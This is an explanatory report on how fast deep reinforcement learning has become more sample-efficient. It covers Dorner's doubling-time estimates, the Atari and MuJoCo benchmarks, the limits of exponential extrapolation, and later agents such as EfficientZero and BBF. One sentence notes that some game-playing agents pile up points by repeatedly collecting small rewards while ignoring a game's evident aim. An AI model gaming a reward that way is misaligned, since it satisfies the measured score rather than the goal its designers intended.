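# Extrapolating Trends in AI Sample Efficiency: Commercial Speed-Ups and Fundamental Limits

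## Sample efficiency, doubling times and two ways a trend can mislead

Sample efficiency measures how little experience or data a machine-learning system needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers use the term most in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such programs can need far more practice than people. A famous one from 2015 used more than a month's worth of play to learn each video game, although people tend to pick up these games quickly.

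Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared published results and estimated that sample efficiency in deep RL, which is RL with neural networks, had doubled every 4 to 24 months, depending on the task and the score. Dorner thought that extrapolating this trend could give badly wrong results in either direction, since commercial demand might speed up progress and fundamental limits might slow it down.

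A sample is one unit of experience or data used in training. It can be a frame of a video game, a robot's action or, for a language model, a token of text (a word or part of one). Because these units differ, a sample count is only meaningful if its unit is stated.

### An agent learning Breakout

The Atari 2600 game Breakout illustrates the basic terms of RL. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and earns points for each brick the ball knocks out. The program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. At every environment step, the agent receives the current screen and chooses an action, and the game returns a new screen and a reward. An episode runs from a reset to a natural end, often the loss of the last life. The score is the sum of the rewards in that episode. These conventions come from the Arcade Learning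 Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing agents. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviews how it has been used.

Most Atari agents repeat the action chosen at each step for several frames, usually four, so a run of 50 million steps is usually a run of 200 million frames. Machado and colleagues recommend counting every frame, including those in which the agent only repeats an action, because how often an agent acts is itself a design choice. They advise against counting episodes because better players survive longer in many games, so an agent that learned early would collect more data than its rivals from the same number of episodes.

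The wasteful program of 2015 was DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN). It received only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that on Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind it and knocked bricks out from the back. The paper also points out that a person playing Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN started without that knowledge. A sample count normally covers only experience of the task itself and leaves out the learner's prior knowledge.

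DQN trained on 200 million frames per game. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, put the full set of 49 games at about 5.2 years of play, or roughly 39 days per game. An agent's training curve plots its score against the number of samples it has used. The curve shows how fast the agent learns, how high it scores, and whether its performance is stable and still rising.

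Scores in different games have different scales, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 1, or 100%. Daley and Amato's table for Breakout lists scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's normalized score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), which is about 13.27, or 1,327%.

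This does not mean thirteen times human ability, because the reference human was a professional games tester, and *GDI* (2021), a paper on RL methods for Atari, argues that such a baseline is far from the best human player. The reference scores also differ between tables, so a normalized score is a fixed target only if everyone uses the same table. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a human score of 30.5 for Breakout, which barely changes DQN's result. For Boxing, however, it lists 12.1 where Daley and Amato have 4.3, which lowers DQN's normalized score from 1,707% to about 598% for the same raw score of 71.8.

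### Counting samples at a fixed score

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a plain measure of data efficiency: the least data with which a method passes a chosen performance threshold. Dorner turned this into a ratio. For a given task, score and algorithm,

sample efficiency = 1 / S

where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task. If one method reaches DQN's Breakout score after 200 million frames and another reaches it after 50 million, the second is four times as sample-efficient. On a plot of training curves, this amounts to drawing a horizontal line at the chosen score and reading off where each curve crosses it.

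One could instead draw a vertical line and compare each method's score after the same number of frames. Dorner preferred the horizontal line because its results are easier to interpret. Needing half as many frames to reach the same score has an obvious meaning in every game, but it is unclear whether twice the score means playing twice as well. Extra points may come quickly in one part of a game and very slowly in another, and in some games an agent can even accumulate points by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human would take to be the aim.

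Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) distinguish two effects of the same improvement in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. The "access effect" is that a given performance takes less data, and the "performance effect" is that a given amount of data yields more performance. Their simple models also show why a method's efficiency gain can vary with the score at which it is measured.

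Let f(d) be the performance of an old method after d samples. If a new method makes each sample worth a times as much, its curve is f(a × d), and the samples needed fall by a factor of a at every score. But if the new method has the same effect as adding c samples, as might happen when an agent carries over what it learned on another task, its curve is f(d + c). With c at 5 million frames, a score that used to take 10 million frames now takes 5 million, so efficiency has doubled. A score that used to take 200 million now takes 195 million, a gain of less than 3%. An efficiency gain, and any doubling time based on it, is therefore specific to the score at which it was measured.

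Comparing methods along a horizontal line, at a chosen score, also has drawbacks. A method that never reaches that score drops out of the comparison. And training curves can cross, so the method that reaches a low score first may be slower to reach a high one.

### Samples, computation and final performance

Faster training is easy to mistake for better sample efficiency. Daley and Amato cut a 200-million-frame DQN run from 25 hours to 9 on a single desktop graphics card. They ran the game on the processor while the graphics card trained the network, whereas in the original program each had to wait for the other. The amount of computation stayed the same, and the agent still used 200 million frames, so its sample efficiency had not changed.

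Compute efficiency is a separate quantity that measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed performance level. In RL, using more computation can often improve sample efficiency. DQN stores past steps in a memory and trains on random draws from it. In Daley and Amato's settings, it makes one learning update, on 32 stored steps, for every four new steps, so each step is used in about eight updates on average. The number of updates per new step is called the replay ratio. Raising it is meant to extract more learning from the experience already collected.

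Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange for three algorithms on simulated control tasks. They fitted the data D needed for a target score as a function of the replay ratio σ:

D ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where α and β are constants that depend on the target. The data requirement falls as σ rises, though never below D_min. Computation grows with the product of network size, batch size (the number of stored steps in each update), σ and D. If quadrupling the replay ratio halves the data needed, then at an unchanged network and batch size the total computation doubles. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds a further choice, between spending computation on more updates and spending it on a larger network. Raising the ratio carelessly can also make an agent worse. Still, a record for few samples may owe as much to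 a willingness to pay for computation as to a better idea.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on prices. Rybkin and colleagues write the total budget as C + δ × D, where C is computation, D is the number of samples and δ is the cost of one sample in units of computation. When a simulator produces frames for almost nothing, δ is close to zero and there is little reason to use fewer of them.

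Final performance, the best score a method reaches with no limit on samples, is a different measure. It can rise simply because researchers let agents play for longer. Dorner's study started from this observation. Atari frames are easy to generate, so a rising record on Atari doesn't necessarily mean that agents learn from fewer samples.

### Why samples matter outside simulation

δ can be large on physical equipment and with real customers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe systems so slow, fragile or expensive that collecting each piece of data takes time or money or risks damage. An agent that learns on such a system has to behave safely while it is still bad at the job, because exploration that would be harmless in Breakout can break a machine. Tucker and colleagues list maintenance, the risk of damage and the work of resetting the task after each attempt as burdens of training robots.

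A method can be impractical simply because it takes too long to learn. Some of the systems that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider make one decision an hour, and others make one every few months. At one decision an hour, 100,000 steps take more than 11 years. Developers often have only one copy of the system, so they cannot shorten the wait by running hundreds in parallel, as they would with a game. If sample efficiency doubled five times, the same learning would take 3,125 steps, or about 130 days, which might be tolerable.

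Good simulators, where they exist, offer a way around the problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that safety, cost or time often keep an agent from practising enough in its real environment, and that a simulator leaves a "reality gap" between the simulation and that environment. Where the gap is wide, sample efficiency largely determines whether learning on the real system is worthwhile. An estimate of how fast sample efficiency improves would then help predict when such uses will arrive. In 2020 Tucker and colleagues knew of no compilation that tracked data efficiency over time, and Dorner tried to supply one for deep RL.

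### The exponential model

Dorner summarized the trends with an exponential curve. Let S(t) be the number of samples that the best available method needs at time t to reach a fixed score on a fixed task, S0 that number at the start, and T the doubling time of sample efficiency. Then

S(t) = S0 × 2^(−t/T)

The number of samples needed halves every period T. If the starting requirement S0 is 200 million frames and T is 11 months, Dorner's estimate for reaching DQN's typical Atari score, then after 66 months the requirement has halved 66/11 = 6 times. It is now 200 million / 2^6, or about 3.1 million frames.

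With samples on a logarithmic scale, the model is a straight downward line. Any two points on the line give the doubling time T, which is the time between them divided by log2 of the ratio of their sample counts. A modest error in T quickly becomes a large error in the projected sample count. Dorner's Atari estimates ranged from 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. Starting from the same 200 million frames, 66 months of progress would reduce the number needed to about 2.1 million at the faster rate and about 15.7 million at the slower rate, more than a sevenfold difference.

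The formula also has no lower limit. At 11 months per doubling, the number of frames needed would fall from 200 million to one in about 25 years. Nobody expects an agent to learn Breakout from a single frame, so the trend must slow at some point.

### Two ways to be wrong

Dorner warns that progress "might speed up a lot" once the first commercial uses of deep RL in the real world create stronger economic incentives for sample efficiency, or "might slow down significantly" as methods approach fundamental limits.

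A speed-up would appear in the data as a shortening doubling time and a steepening line on the logarithmic plot. If T fell from 11 months to 6, the next 66 months would bring 11 halvings of the samples needed instead of six, which is a 2,048-fold reduction instead of a 64-fold one. A limit would appear as a lengthening doubling time and a flattening line. If T rose to 22 months, the same period would bring three halvings, an eightfold reduction.

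Neither pattern is enough to establish its cause. A doubling time can lengthen because researchers have lost interest in a benchmark that still has plenty of room for improvement, or shorten because they have begun tuning their programs' settings to work with few samples, even without commercial demand. Dorner also worried about tuning because it tends to bring quick gains and then diminishing ones, and because good settings often do not carry over to new problems. A trend that owed much to tuning could therefore slow down long before it reached any fundamental limit.

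The two halves of the warning are compatible. Sample efficiency could be near its limit on an old game that agents already learn from little play, while improving faster than ever on a robot task that companies will pay for. Efficiency on a single task could also speed up and slow down at different times, and a single average would not show the change. Suppose efficiency doubles every 6 months for 33 months and then every 66 months for another 33. That gives five and a half doublings and then half a doubling, or six in 66 months. The average doubling time is 11 months, the same as in the steady case, but a forecaster who extrapolated from it would expect progress at six times the current rate.

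## The measured trends in published training curves, 2015 to 2020

Replicating deep RL results is difficult and laborious, so Dorner took sample counts from other researchers' published training curves instead of training agents. For each method, Dorner found where the curve first reached a chosen score and recorded how many samples the agent had used by then.

The curves cover Atari and two kinds of simulated movement. The Atari score is the median human-normalized score over 57 games, meaning the score on the middle game when all 57 are ranked. The movement tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and a sample is one step of the simulation. In the state-based control tasks (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), the agent has to move a body forward and receives the state of the simulation as numbers. For the pixel-based control tasks (Walker Walk, Cheetah Run,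 Finger Spin and Ball in Cup Catch, all from the DeepMind Control Suite), Dorner used results for agents that see only images.

Dorner started with familiar papers, then searched Google Scholar for papers citing each benchmark or its first major deep RL application, checking the top 30 results for all years, for 2019 onwards and for 2020. Dorner then followed up every comparable result cited in the collected papers, and repeated this until nothing new turned up. Dorner dated each result by its first public version, usually a preprint, and excluded many results because a plot had unclear axes or too little detail near zero. For Atari, 13 methods had usable curves.

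### From curves to a doubling time

Dorner recorded the state of the art at each paper's date, even if the paper didn't improve on it. If the record for some score was 50 million frames and a new method needed 70 million, the data point for the new paper's date was still 50 million. The slope of a straight line fitted to all these points, with samples on a logarithmic scale, gives the doubling time. Papers that set no record flatten the line, so the estimate accounts for periods of stagnation, but it also depends on when those papers appeared.

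Dorner also tried two other fits. One uses only the papers that set records. The other treats the record as a step function, which stays level until somebody improves on it, and fits a line to all of it up to a chosen end date.

The Atari targets were the scores of DQN and three of its successors. Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of its actions. Dueling DQN estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action would add. C51 predicts the probabilities of different future rewards, where DQN predicts only their average. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, list median scores of 79% for DQN, 117% for Double DQN, 151% for Dueling DQN and 164% for C51. Dorner's doubling times for these targets, in months, were:

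| Score to reach | All papers (main method) | Records only | Staircase to November 2019 | Staircase to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The main method's column, rounded, is the source of the 10 to 18 months that Dorner gives for Atari.

For state-based control, the main method gave doubling times that averaged 11 months and ranged from 4.8 months (for a score of 6,000 on Humanoid) to 24 months (for a score of 1,000 on Hopper). For pixel-based control, doubling times averaged 5 months and ranged from about 4 to 9. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes these findings as a range of 5 to 18 months, which excludes the slowest Hopper result and most of the pixel-based results.

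The target score could affect the doubling time as much as the task did. On Hopper, efficiency doubled every 24 months for a score of 1,000 but every 8 months for a score of 3,000. The higher target had the shorter doubling time in all five state-based tasks, but on Atari the two highest targets had the longest doubling times.

### One record, four estimates

The estimates for C51 range from 1.2 to 42.6 months, although they all describe the same history. The measured record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years.

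That change was almost certainly Rainbow. C51, published in July 2017, was trained for 200 million frames. In October 2017, Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN, including C51's, into Rainbow, which passed the best score of every earlier method in their comparison within 44 million frames. The drop from 200 million to 44 million frames is about 2.2 halvings in about two and a half months, so these two records alone give a doubling time of 1.2 months for sample efficiency.

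The staircase tells a much slower story because it includes the years that followed. Suppose the record falls by h halvings in a single step, a months into a period of L months. The least-squares line through that staircase falls by

6 × h × a × (L − a) / L³

halvings per month. With h = 2.2, a = 2.5 and an L of nearly 37 months, up to August 2020, the doubling time comes to about 44 months. If the period ends in November 2019, L is 28 and the doubling time is about 26 months. Both are close to Dorner's figures. Nobody improved the measured record between the two end dates, and those nine months without news raised the estimate by two thirds. The main method's 17.8 months lies in between because its weights depend on how many papers appeared, whatever the gaps between them.

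C51 is the extreme case. Dorner found that the choice of fit usually mattered less than the choice of task and score. For DQN's score, the four estimates range only from 8.2 to 12.2 months, but over five years that is the difference between a 160-fold and a 30-fold improvement. The staircase gave the fastest estimate on most pixel-based tasks, because it puts a lot of weight on improvements over D4PG, a weak early method.

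Progress on Atari was uneven. Scores barely improved in 2016: more than a year and a half separated Dueling DQN from C51, and the median rose only from 151% to 164%. Dorner suggests that researchers had made the easy gains in 2015 and needed a breakthrough to make more. C51's approach, which predicts a distribution of rewards, seems to have been that breakthrough, since refinements and combinations followed quickly. Rainbow reached a median of 223% within months.

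The 11-month figure for DQN's score also reflects a similar burst of progress. Rainbow matched DQN after 7 million frames, compared with DQN's full 200 million. That is 4.8 halvings in 32 months, or one every 6.6 months. Progress then slowed, and in 2020 Dorner found no improvement on the 2018 record for sample efficiency on the 57 games. The 11-month figure might be too pessimistic, since Dorner could not obtain a training curve for MuZero, a very strong program from 2019. Either way, it averages over rapid progress and a pause, and a forecaster in 2020 could not tell from the curve whether progress would speed up again or stay slow.

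### Record scores used ever more frames

While the number of frames needed for a given score was falling, the number that researchers actually used was rising. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, a 450-fold increase that corresponds to a doubling about every 7 months. In playing time, this is a rise from about 39 days per game to 47.6 years. (Dorner's paper has 38.6 hours for the earlier figure, a slip for days, as the 38.5 days in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) confirm.)

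Even so, training times fell because developers ran many copies of a game at once on faster hardware. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, while MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours, processing 1,900 times as many frames per second.

Dorner compared two series of record scores to see how much the extra frames contributed. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when any number of frames was allowed, and about every 23 months under a limit of 200 million frames per game. Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more computation. The split is rough because both series contain few records and the slope of the unrestricted one is especially uncertain.

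MuZero's results differ widely between the two series. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the program, reports a median score of 2,041% with 20 billion frames, and 731% with 200 million frames for a version called MuZero Reanalyze. The first score is about 2.8 times the second, but MuZero used 100 times as many frames to reach it.

Agent57, the 90-billion-frame project, aimed instead to beat the human baseline on all 57 games (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*). MuZero had managed 51 and another program, R2D2, had managed 52, but they often learned nothing on the games they failed. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of a run, so an agent has trouble telling which early mistake slowed it down. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before its first reward. Kapturowski, Campos and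 colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, report that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score on the last game, and they reduced the requirement to 390 million.

Neither of Dorner's Atari measures reflects much of this kind of progress. Going from failure to success on the hardest games barely changes a median, and if no earlier method reached the target score, there is no earlier sample count to compare with. The measured doubling times therefore cover only problems that earlier methods had already solved, and Dorner acknowledges that one could argue that solving new problems is the greater part of progress in sample efficiency.

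### Walker Walk and the single sample

Dorner illustrated the exponential model's implications with Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated body has to walk and can score up to 1,000. The number of samples needed to score 400 had been halving about every 5 months. Dorner calculated that if this continued, within six and a half years an agent would need only one sample to reach that score.

Those two numbers imply that the record in 2020 was near 50,000 steps, since six and a half years is 78 months, or 15.6 halvings of five months each, and 2^15.6 is about 50,000. This is consistent with other results from that year. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), the DrQ method averages 612 on Walker Walk after 100,000 steps, so it probably passed 400 well before then. Dorner's unrounded estimate is 4.5 months per doubling, which would bring the single-sample date forward by about eight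 months.

The projection becomes implausible long before it reaches one sample. An episode of Walker Walk lasts 1,000 steps, so 50,000 steps are 50 attempts at walking. If the trend continued at the same rate for another 28 months, until around the end of 2022, the agent would have to learn within its first attempt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists a best score of 673 after 100,000 steps among agents that learn Walker Walk from images, hardly better than DrQ's 612. A method that could reach 400 in about 1,000 steps would presumably have scored far higher by 100,000.

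So the exponential trend has to break, but the calculation gives only the latest possible date. Its only assumption about the task is that an agent needs at least one sample to learn it. The true floor, the smallest number of samples from which anyone could learn the task given what the learner already knows, may be much higher. Starting from 50,000 steps, the trend could continue for nearly four years if the floor is 100 steps, but for only about a year if it is 10,000.

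The past trend doesn't reveal the floor either. Suppose the requirement approaches a floor F as

S(t) = F + A × 2^(−t/T)

where A is the part of the initial requirement that progress can remove. While S is still 16 times F, it lies only about 7% above a pure exponential. Published results are much noisier than that. For example, the DrQ paper and the 2022 survey both list soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, learning Walker Walk from the simulator's state. After the same 100,000 steps, one gives a score of 604 and the other 891. A forecaster could be quite near a floor and still see a straight line.

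### Where the gains came from

In all three groups of tasks, almost every improvement in sample efficiency came from off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm learns from the actions of its current version, so it has to collect new samples whenever the agent changes. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the actions of earlier versions, so it can use each sample for many updates. DQN does this by storing past steps in memory, and Kumaran and Hassabis report that its performance deteriorated severely when they turned the memory off.

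Rainbow makes better use of the same memory. It replays steps more often if it predicted them badly, and it learns from the rewards of three successive steps at a time, so information about a reward more quickly reaches the actions that led to it. Hessel and colleagues removed Rainbow's six components one at a time and found that these two mattered most. The complete agent did better than the versions without them in 53 of the 57 games.

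Two other ideas helped on both Atari and control tasks. One is to use a second network to check the value estimates of the first, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. The other is better exploration, for example by adding noise to the network or rewarding varied behaviour. Such gains don't simply add up. Removing the check on overestimation from Rainbow made little difference to its median score, although adding it to plain DQN had brought a clear improvement.

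An agent can also save samples by learning a model of its environment that predicts the results of its actions. Training on these predictions takes computation but no new samples. Small errors accumulate over long sequences of predictions, so some successful methods predict only short sequences that start from situations the agent has actually encountered. Learned models brought large gains on control tasks. On Atari, Dorner judged that they still fell short of DQN, though MuZero, which plans with a learned model, is a clear exception.

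On pixel-based tasks, an agent has to learn to interpret images before it can learn to move. In the 2022 survey's table for Walker Walk, SAC scores 891 after 100,000 steps when it receives the simulator's state and 42 when it receives images, and its score from images is still 42 after 500,000 steps. To improve learning from images, researchers added auxiliary objectives, extra training goals that help the agent form a useful summary of the images. Some agents learn to compress and reconstruct images. DrQ trains SAC to give the same value to altered copies of one image, which is how it reached 612.

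Much of the fast progress on pixel-based control was therefore catching up with agents that receive the state directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* treats the state-based score as an approximate upper limit for agents that learn from images. DrQ had already caught up by 500,000 steps, with a score of 921. This source of progress will run out as the gap closes at smaller sample counts too, which is a reason to doubt that a 5-month doubling time can last.

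Tuning alone also made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient when data was very scarce, but it required up to 32 times as much computation per sample. The DQN family's original gains depended less on computation. The variants used networks of the same size, and Hessel and colleagues report that a full run took about 10 days on one graphics card, with run times differing by less than 20% across the variants they compared.

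### Weaknesses that matter for extrapolation

Dorner chose popular tasks, and a task probably stays popular partly because researchers keep making progress on it. So the measured rates may be higher than those on a typical problem, and especially than those on games that are hard to explore.

Early results may also understate how sample-efficient the early algorithms could have been. When frames were easy to generate and most researchers wanted high final scores, few had a reason to tune their agents to learn from little data. If later researchers did, part of the trend reflects a change in priorities. Dorner thought the effect was probably small, because otherwise early methods would have needed clearly more samples than the fitted lines suggest, and they did not. But the lines were fitted to those same early results, and a gradual change in priorities would just have made the lines steeper.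 Settling the question would require rerunning the old algorithms with settings chosen for sample efficiency, as Dorner recommends.

Reading the curves adds some error. A fluctuating curve may touch the target by luck before the agent has reliably learned to reach it. Atari training curves also tended to peak below the final scores in the same papers, and DQN had the second-largest shortfall, which makes its score an easier target and could exaggerate later progress. According to *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, the reported results of SLAC, a pixel-based method, leave out 100,000 steps of initial exploration. Dorner, who had a figure of 10,000 from a later version of the SLAC paper, found that adding the missing steps changed the doubling times by at most 0.3 months.

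Researchers usually count only the samples from the final training run and leave out the far larger number used while trying other designs and settings. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, needed less than a third of its original training time when its developers retrained it with the finished design. On a physical machine, each of those earlier runs would have taken time and money, unless good settings could be found in a simulator and carried over.

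None of the tasks involved a real robot. Few researchers used the robot benchmarks that existed. A 2018 benchmark had 31 citations, but only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. Dorner also did not measure progress in making simulators more realistic or in transferring skills from simulation to the real world. Progress in either could reduce the practice a robot needs without changing the Atari and MuJoCo trends, so useful applications could arrive sooner than those trends suggest.

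In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as the actions of human operators. Many companies may prefer this because an untrained agent never has to control the equipment. But the agent cannot choose what to try, so it gains nothing from better exploration, which was one source of the measured progress. Dorner therefore expected sample efficiency to improve more slowly in offline RL than in RL generally over the long run.

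## What the same benchmarks have shown since 2020

Dorner's data end in August 2020, so later results can test the trend on data not used to fit it. On Atari, the number of frames needed to match DQN kept falling at roughly the old rate into the early 2020s, but progress is much harder to see at the scores researchers now aim for. On Walker Walk, agents need far more than the handful of steps that the old trend implies for late 2026.

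### EfficientZero

In 2021 a program called EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance on Atari with about 500 times less data. DQN had used 200 million frames per game, while EfficientZero used 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, which is 111 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games for agents that learn from little data, sets the same limit. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) notes that the professional tester behind the human reference scores also had about two hours of practice per game.

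EfficientZero is a variant of MuZero, and both plan with a learned model. One network compresses the current screen into a list of numbers, the latent state. Another uses a latent state and an action to predict the next latent state and the reward. A third estimates how much reward will follow from there. This lets the agent try out actions without playing them. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of imagined action sequences, extending the promising branches furthest. The agent uses the result to choose its move, and training teaches the network to propose, without searching, the actions that the search found.

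A model that learns mainly from rewards gets little training signal when points are rare. EfficientZero adds a self-supervised objective, a training goal that needs no reward. After each real step, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one computed from the actual next screen, so the model can learn how the game works even from steps that score no points.

A 500-fold reduction is about nine doublings of sample efficiency. EfficientZero appeared about 81 months after the DQN paper of February 2015, which implies a doubling time of about 9 months. Dorner's main estimate of the doubling time for DQN's score was 10.8 months. At that rate, reaching the score would have required 1.1 million frames by the time EfficientZero appeared, whereas EfficientZero used 0.4 million.

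The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Dorner's target was DQN's median score over 57 games, while the EfficientZero comparison covers only 26. Those 26 are not a random sample. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe them as requiring neither advanced exploration nor memory. Results also vary by game. EfficientZero averages 414 points on Breakout, slightly more than the 401 Daley and Amato list for DQN, but only 53 on Boxing, where DQN has 72.

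### Matching older agents on 55 games

In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues made a better test possible by running their agent BBF on 55 Atari games, including 29 that are not in Atari 100k. They also used sticky actions, which means that the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of executing the one the agent chose. This stops an agent from succeeding by memorizing an exact sequence of actions.

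BBF builds on DQN and Rainbow and, like them, does not search ahead. It gets more from each sample mainly by using a larger network and reusing stored steps more heavily. Its replay ratio is 8, compared with 0.25 for DQN. Learning so often from so little data normally makes a network overfit to its early experience, so every 40,000 updates BBF resets the network's last layers and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. It then relearns from its stored steps.

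After each reset, BBF also changes two settings that control how it learns from rewards. It starts by summing the rewards from ten successive steps before adding its estimate of later rewards, then reduces the ten steps to three. Using more steps spreads information about rewards faster but less accurately. Meanwhile, BBF raises the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards, from 0.97 to 0.997. Rewards count over roughly 1/(1 − discount factor) steps, so the agent's time horizon grows from about 33 steps to about 333.

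With 100,000 steps, BBF approximately matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data, both on the 26 benchmark games and on the 29 others. The others were clearly harder for both algorithms. The 500-fold gain therefore doesn't depend on the benchmark's choice of games, although nobody demonstrated it on the wider set until 2023.

These results allow several estimates at a fixed score:

| Score to match | Games | Frames then | Frames later | Doublings | Months between agents | Doubling time |
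|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, fully trained | 26 | 200 million | 0.4 million (EfficientZero) | 9.0 | 81 | 9 months |
| DQN, fully trained | 55 | 200 million | 0.4 million (BBF) | 9.0 | 100 | 11 months |
| DQN after 256 hours of play | 55 | 55 million | 0.4 million (BBF) | 7.1 | 100 | 14 months |
| Rainbow after 80 million frames | 55 | 80 million | 4 million (BBF) | 4.3 | 68 | 16 months |

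The second and third rows describe the same BBF result. Schwarzer and colleagues compare it in one place with DQN's full run, about 926 hours of play, and in another with DQN after 256 hours. Both comparisons can be roughly right if DQN's curve is nearly flat between those points. But on a flat curve, a small difference in score greatly changes the number of hours DQN needs to match BBF. Here, using 256 hours instead of 926 lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 14.

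The last row uses a weaker version of BBF with a replay ratio of 2, so it may understate progress. Its 16 months is still close to the 15 to 18 months that Dorner found for the two highest Atari targets, so the old estimates held up well up to 2023. But the comparisons start in 2015 or 2017, so they average over years that Dorner had already measured and can hide a recent slowdown.

### Atari 100k scores, 2019 to 2026

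Most of the evidence for later years consists of scores after 100,000 steps. Researchers increasingly summarize these with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the normalized scores from all games and runs, so that a few very high scores can't dominate the result.

*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for DreamerV3, DIAMOND, Simulus and EASimulus in the table below. The other scores come from Schwarzer and colleagues. All cover the same 26 games, and a score of 1 equals the human reference.

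| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER (tuned Rainbow) | 2019 | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 2 | 1 |
| SPR | 2021 | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.337 | 6 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 14 | 1.2, with large batches |
| SR-SPR | 2023 | 1.272 | 0.685 | 0.631 | 9 | up to 16 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 | 8 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.150 | 0.575 | 0.521 | 10 | learns from imagined play |
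| DIAMOND | 2024 | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 | 11 | learns from imagined play |
| Simulus | 2025 | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 | 12 | learns from imagined play |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 | 12 | learns from imagined play |

EfficientZero's batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so the two agents reuse data to a similar extent despite their different replay ratios.

The last four agents practise inside a learned model of the game (a world model) and don't search ahead before each real move. EASimulus is Simulus with the added task of predicting which parts of the observation are about to change. Peng and colleagues describe its IQM as the first above human level among agents with learned models, excluding those that search ahead. EfficientZero, which does search ahead, had reached 1.020 in 2021.

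EfficientZero V2, a successor from 2024, is also missing from these comparisons. Feigenbaum and colleagues credit it with strong results on standard benchmarks but do not compare it with their own agent. A forecaster who relied on the 2026 comparison tables would therefore miss EfficientZero V2 and might underestimate the record.

Scores for the same agent also differ between papers. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists DreamerV3 with a mean of 1.25 and a median of 0.49, while Peng and colleagues list 1.150 and 0.575. *NASDAQ* also lists an IQM of 0.43 for SPR, compared with 0.337 in the table above. Small gains between papers are therefore hard to interpret. For example, the gap between EfficientZero and BBF is only 0.025, and EfficientZero's scores come from three runs per game.

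### Buying a higher score with computation

Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to improve BBF by combining five copies into an agent called MeanQ-BBF. Each copy has its own memory and separately estimates the value of each action. The agent averages these estimates to choose actions and to set training targets, so the copies' errors partly cancel out.

At a replay ratio of 2, with five runs per game, MeanQ-BBF reached an IQM of 0.96 and BBF reached 0.84. A single BBF network, widened until it was slightly larger than MeanQ-BBF's five networks combined, scored 0.72, which is worse than the original BBF, so the extra parameters helped only when they were used as an ensemble. MeanQ-BBF needed about 8.1 times as many GPU-hours as BBF, partly because computing the targets for each of its five networks requires running all five.

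BBF had already scored 1.045 at a replay ratio of 8, so this is not a new record. Raising the replay ratio probably also takes less compute than using the ensemble. BBF's compute grows roughly in proportion to its number of updates, so going from a ratio of 2 to 8 should take about four times as much, half of what the ensemble needs. The scores come from different laboratories' runs, and nobody has yet shown what the ensemble would add at the higher ratio, though Feigenbaum and colleagues expect it to help there too.

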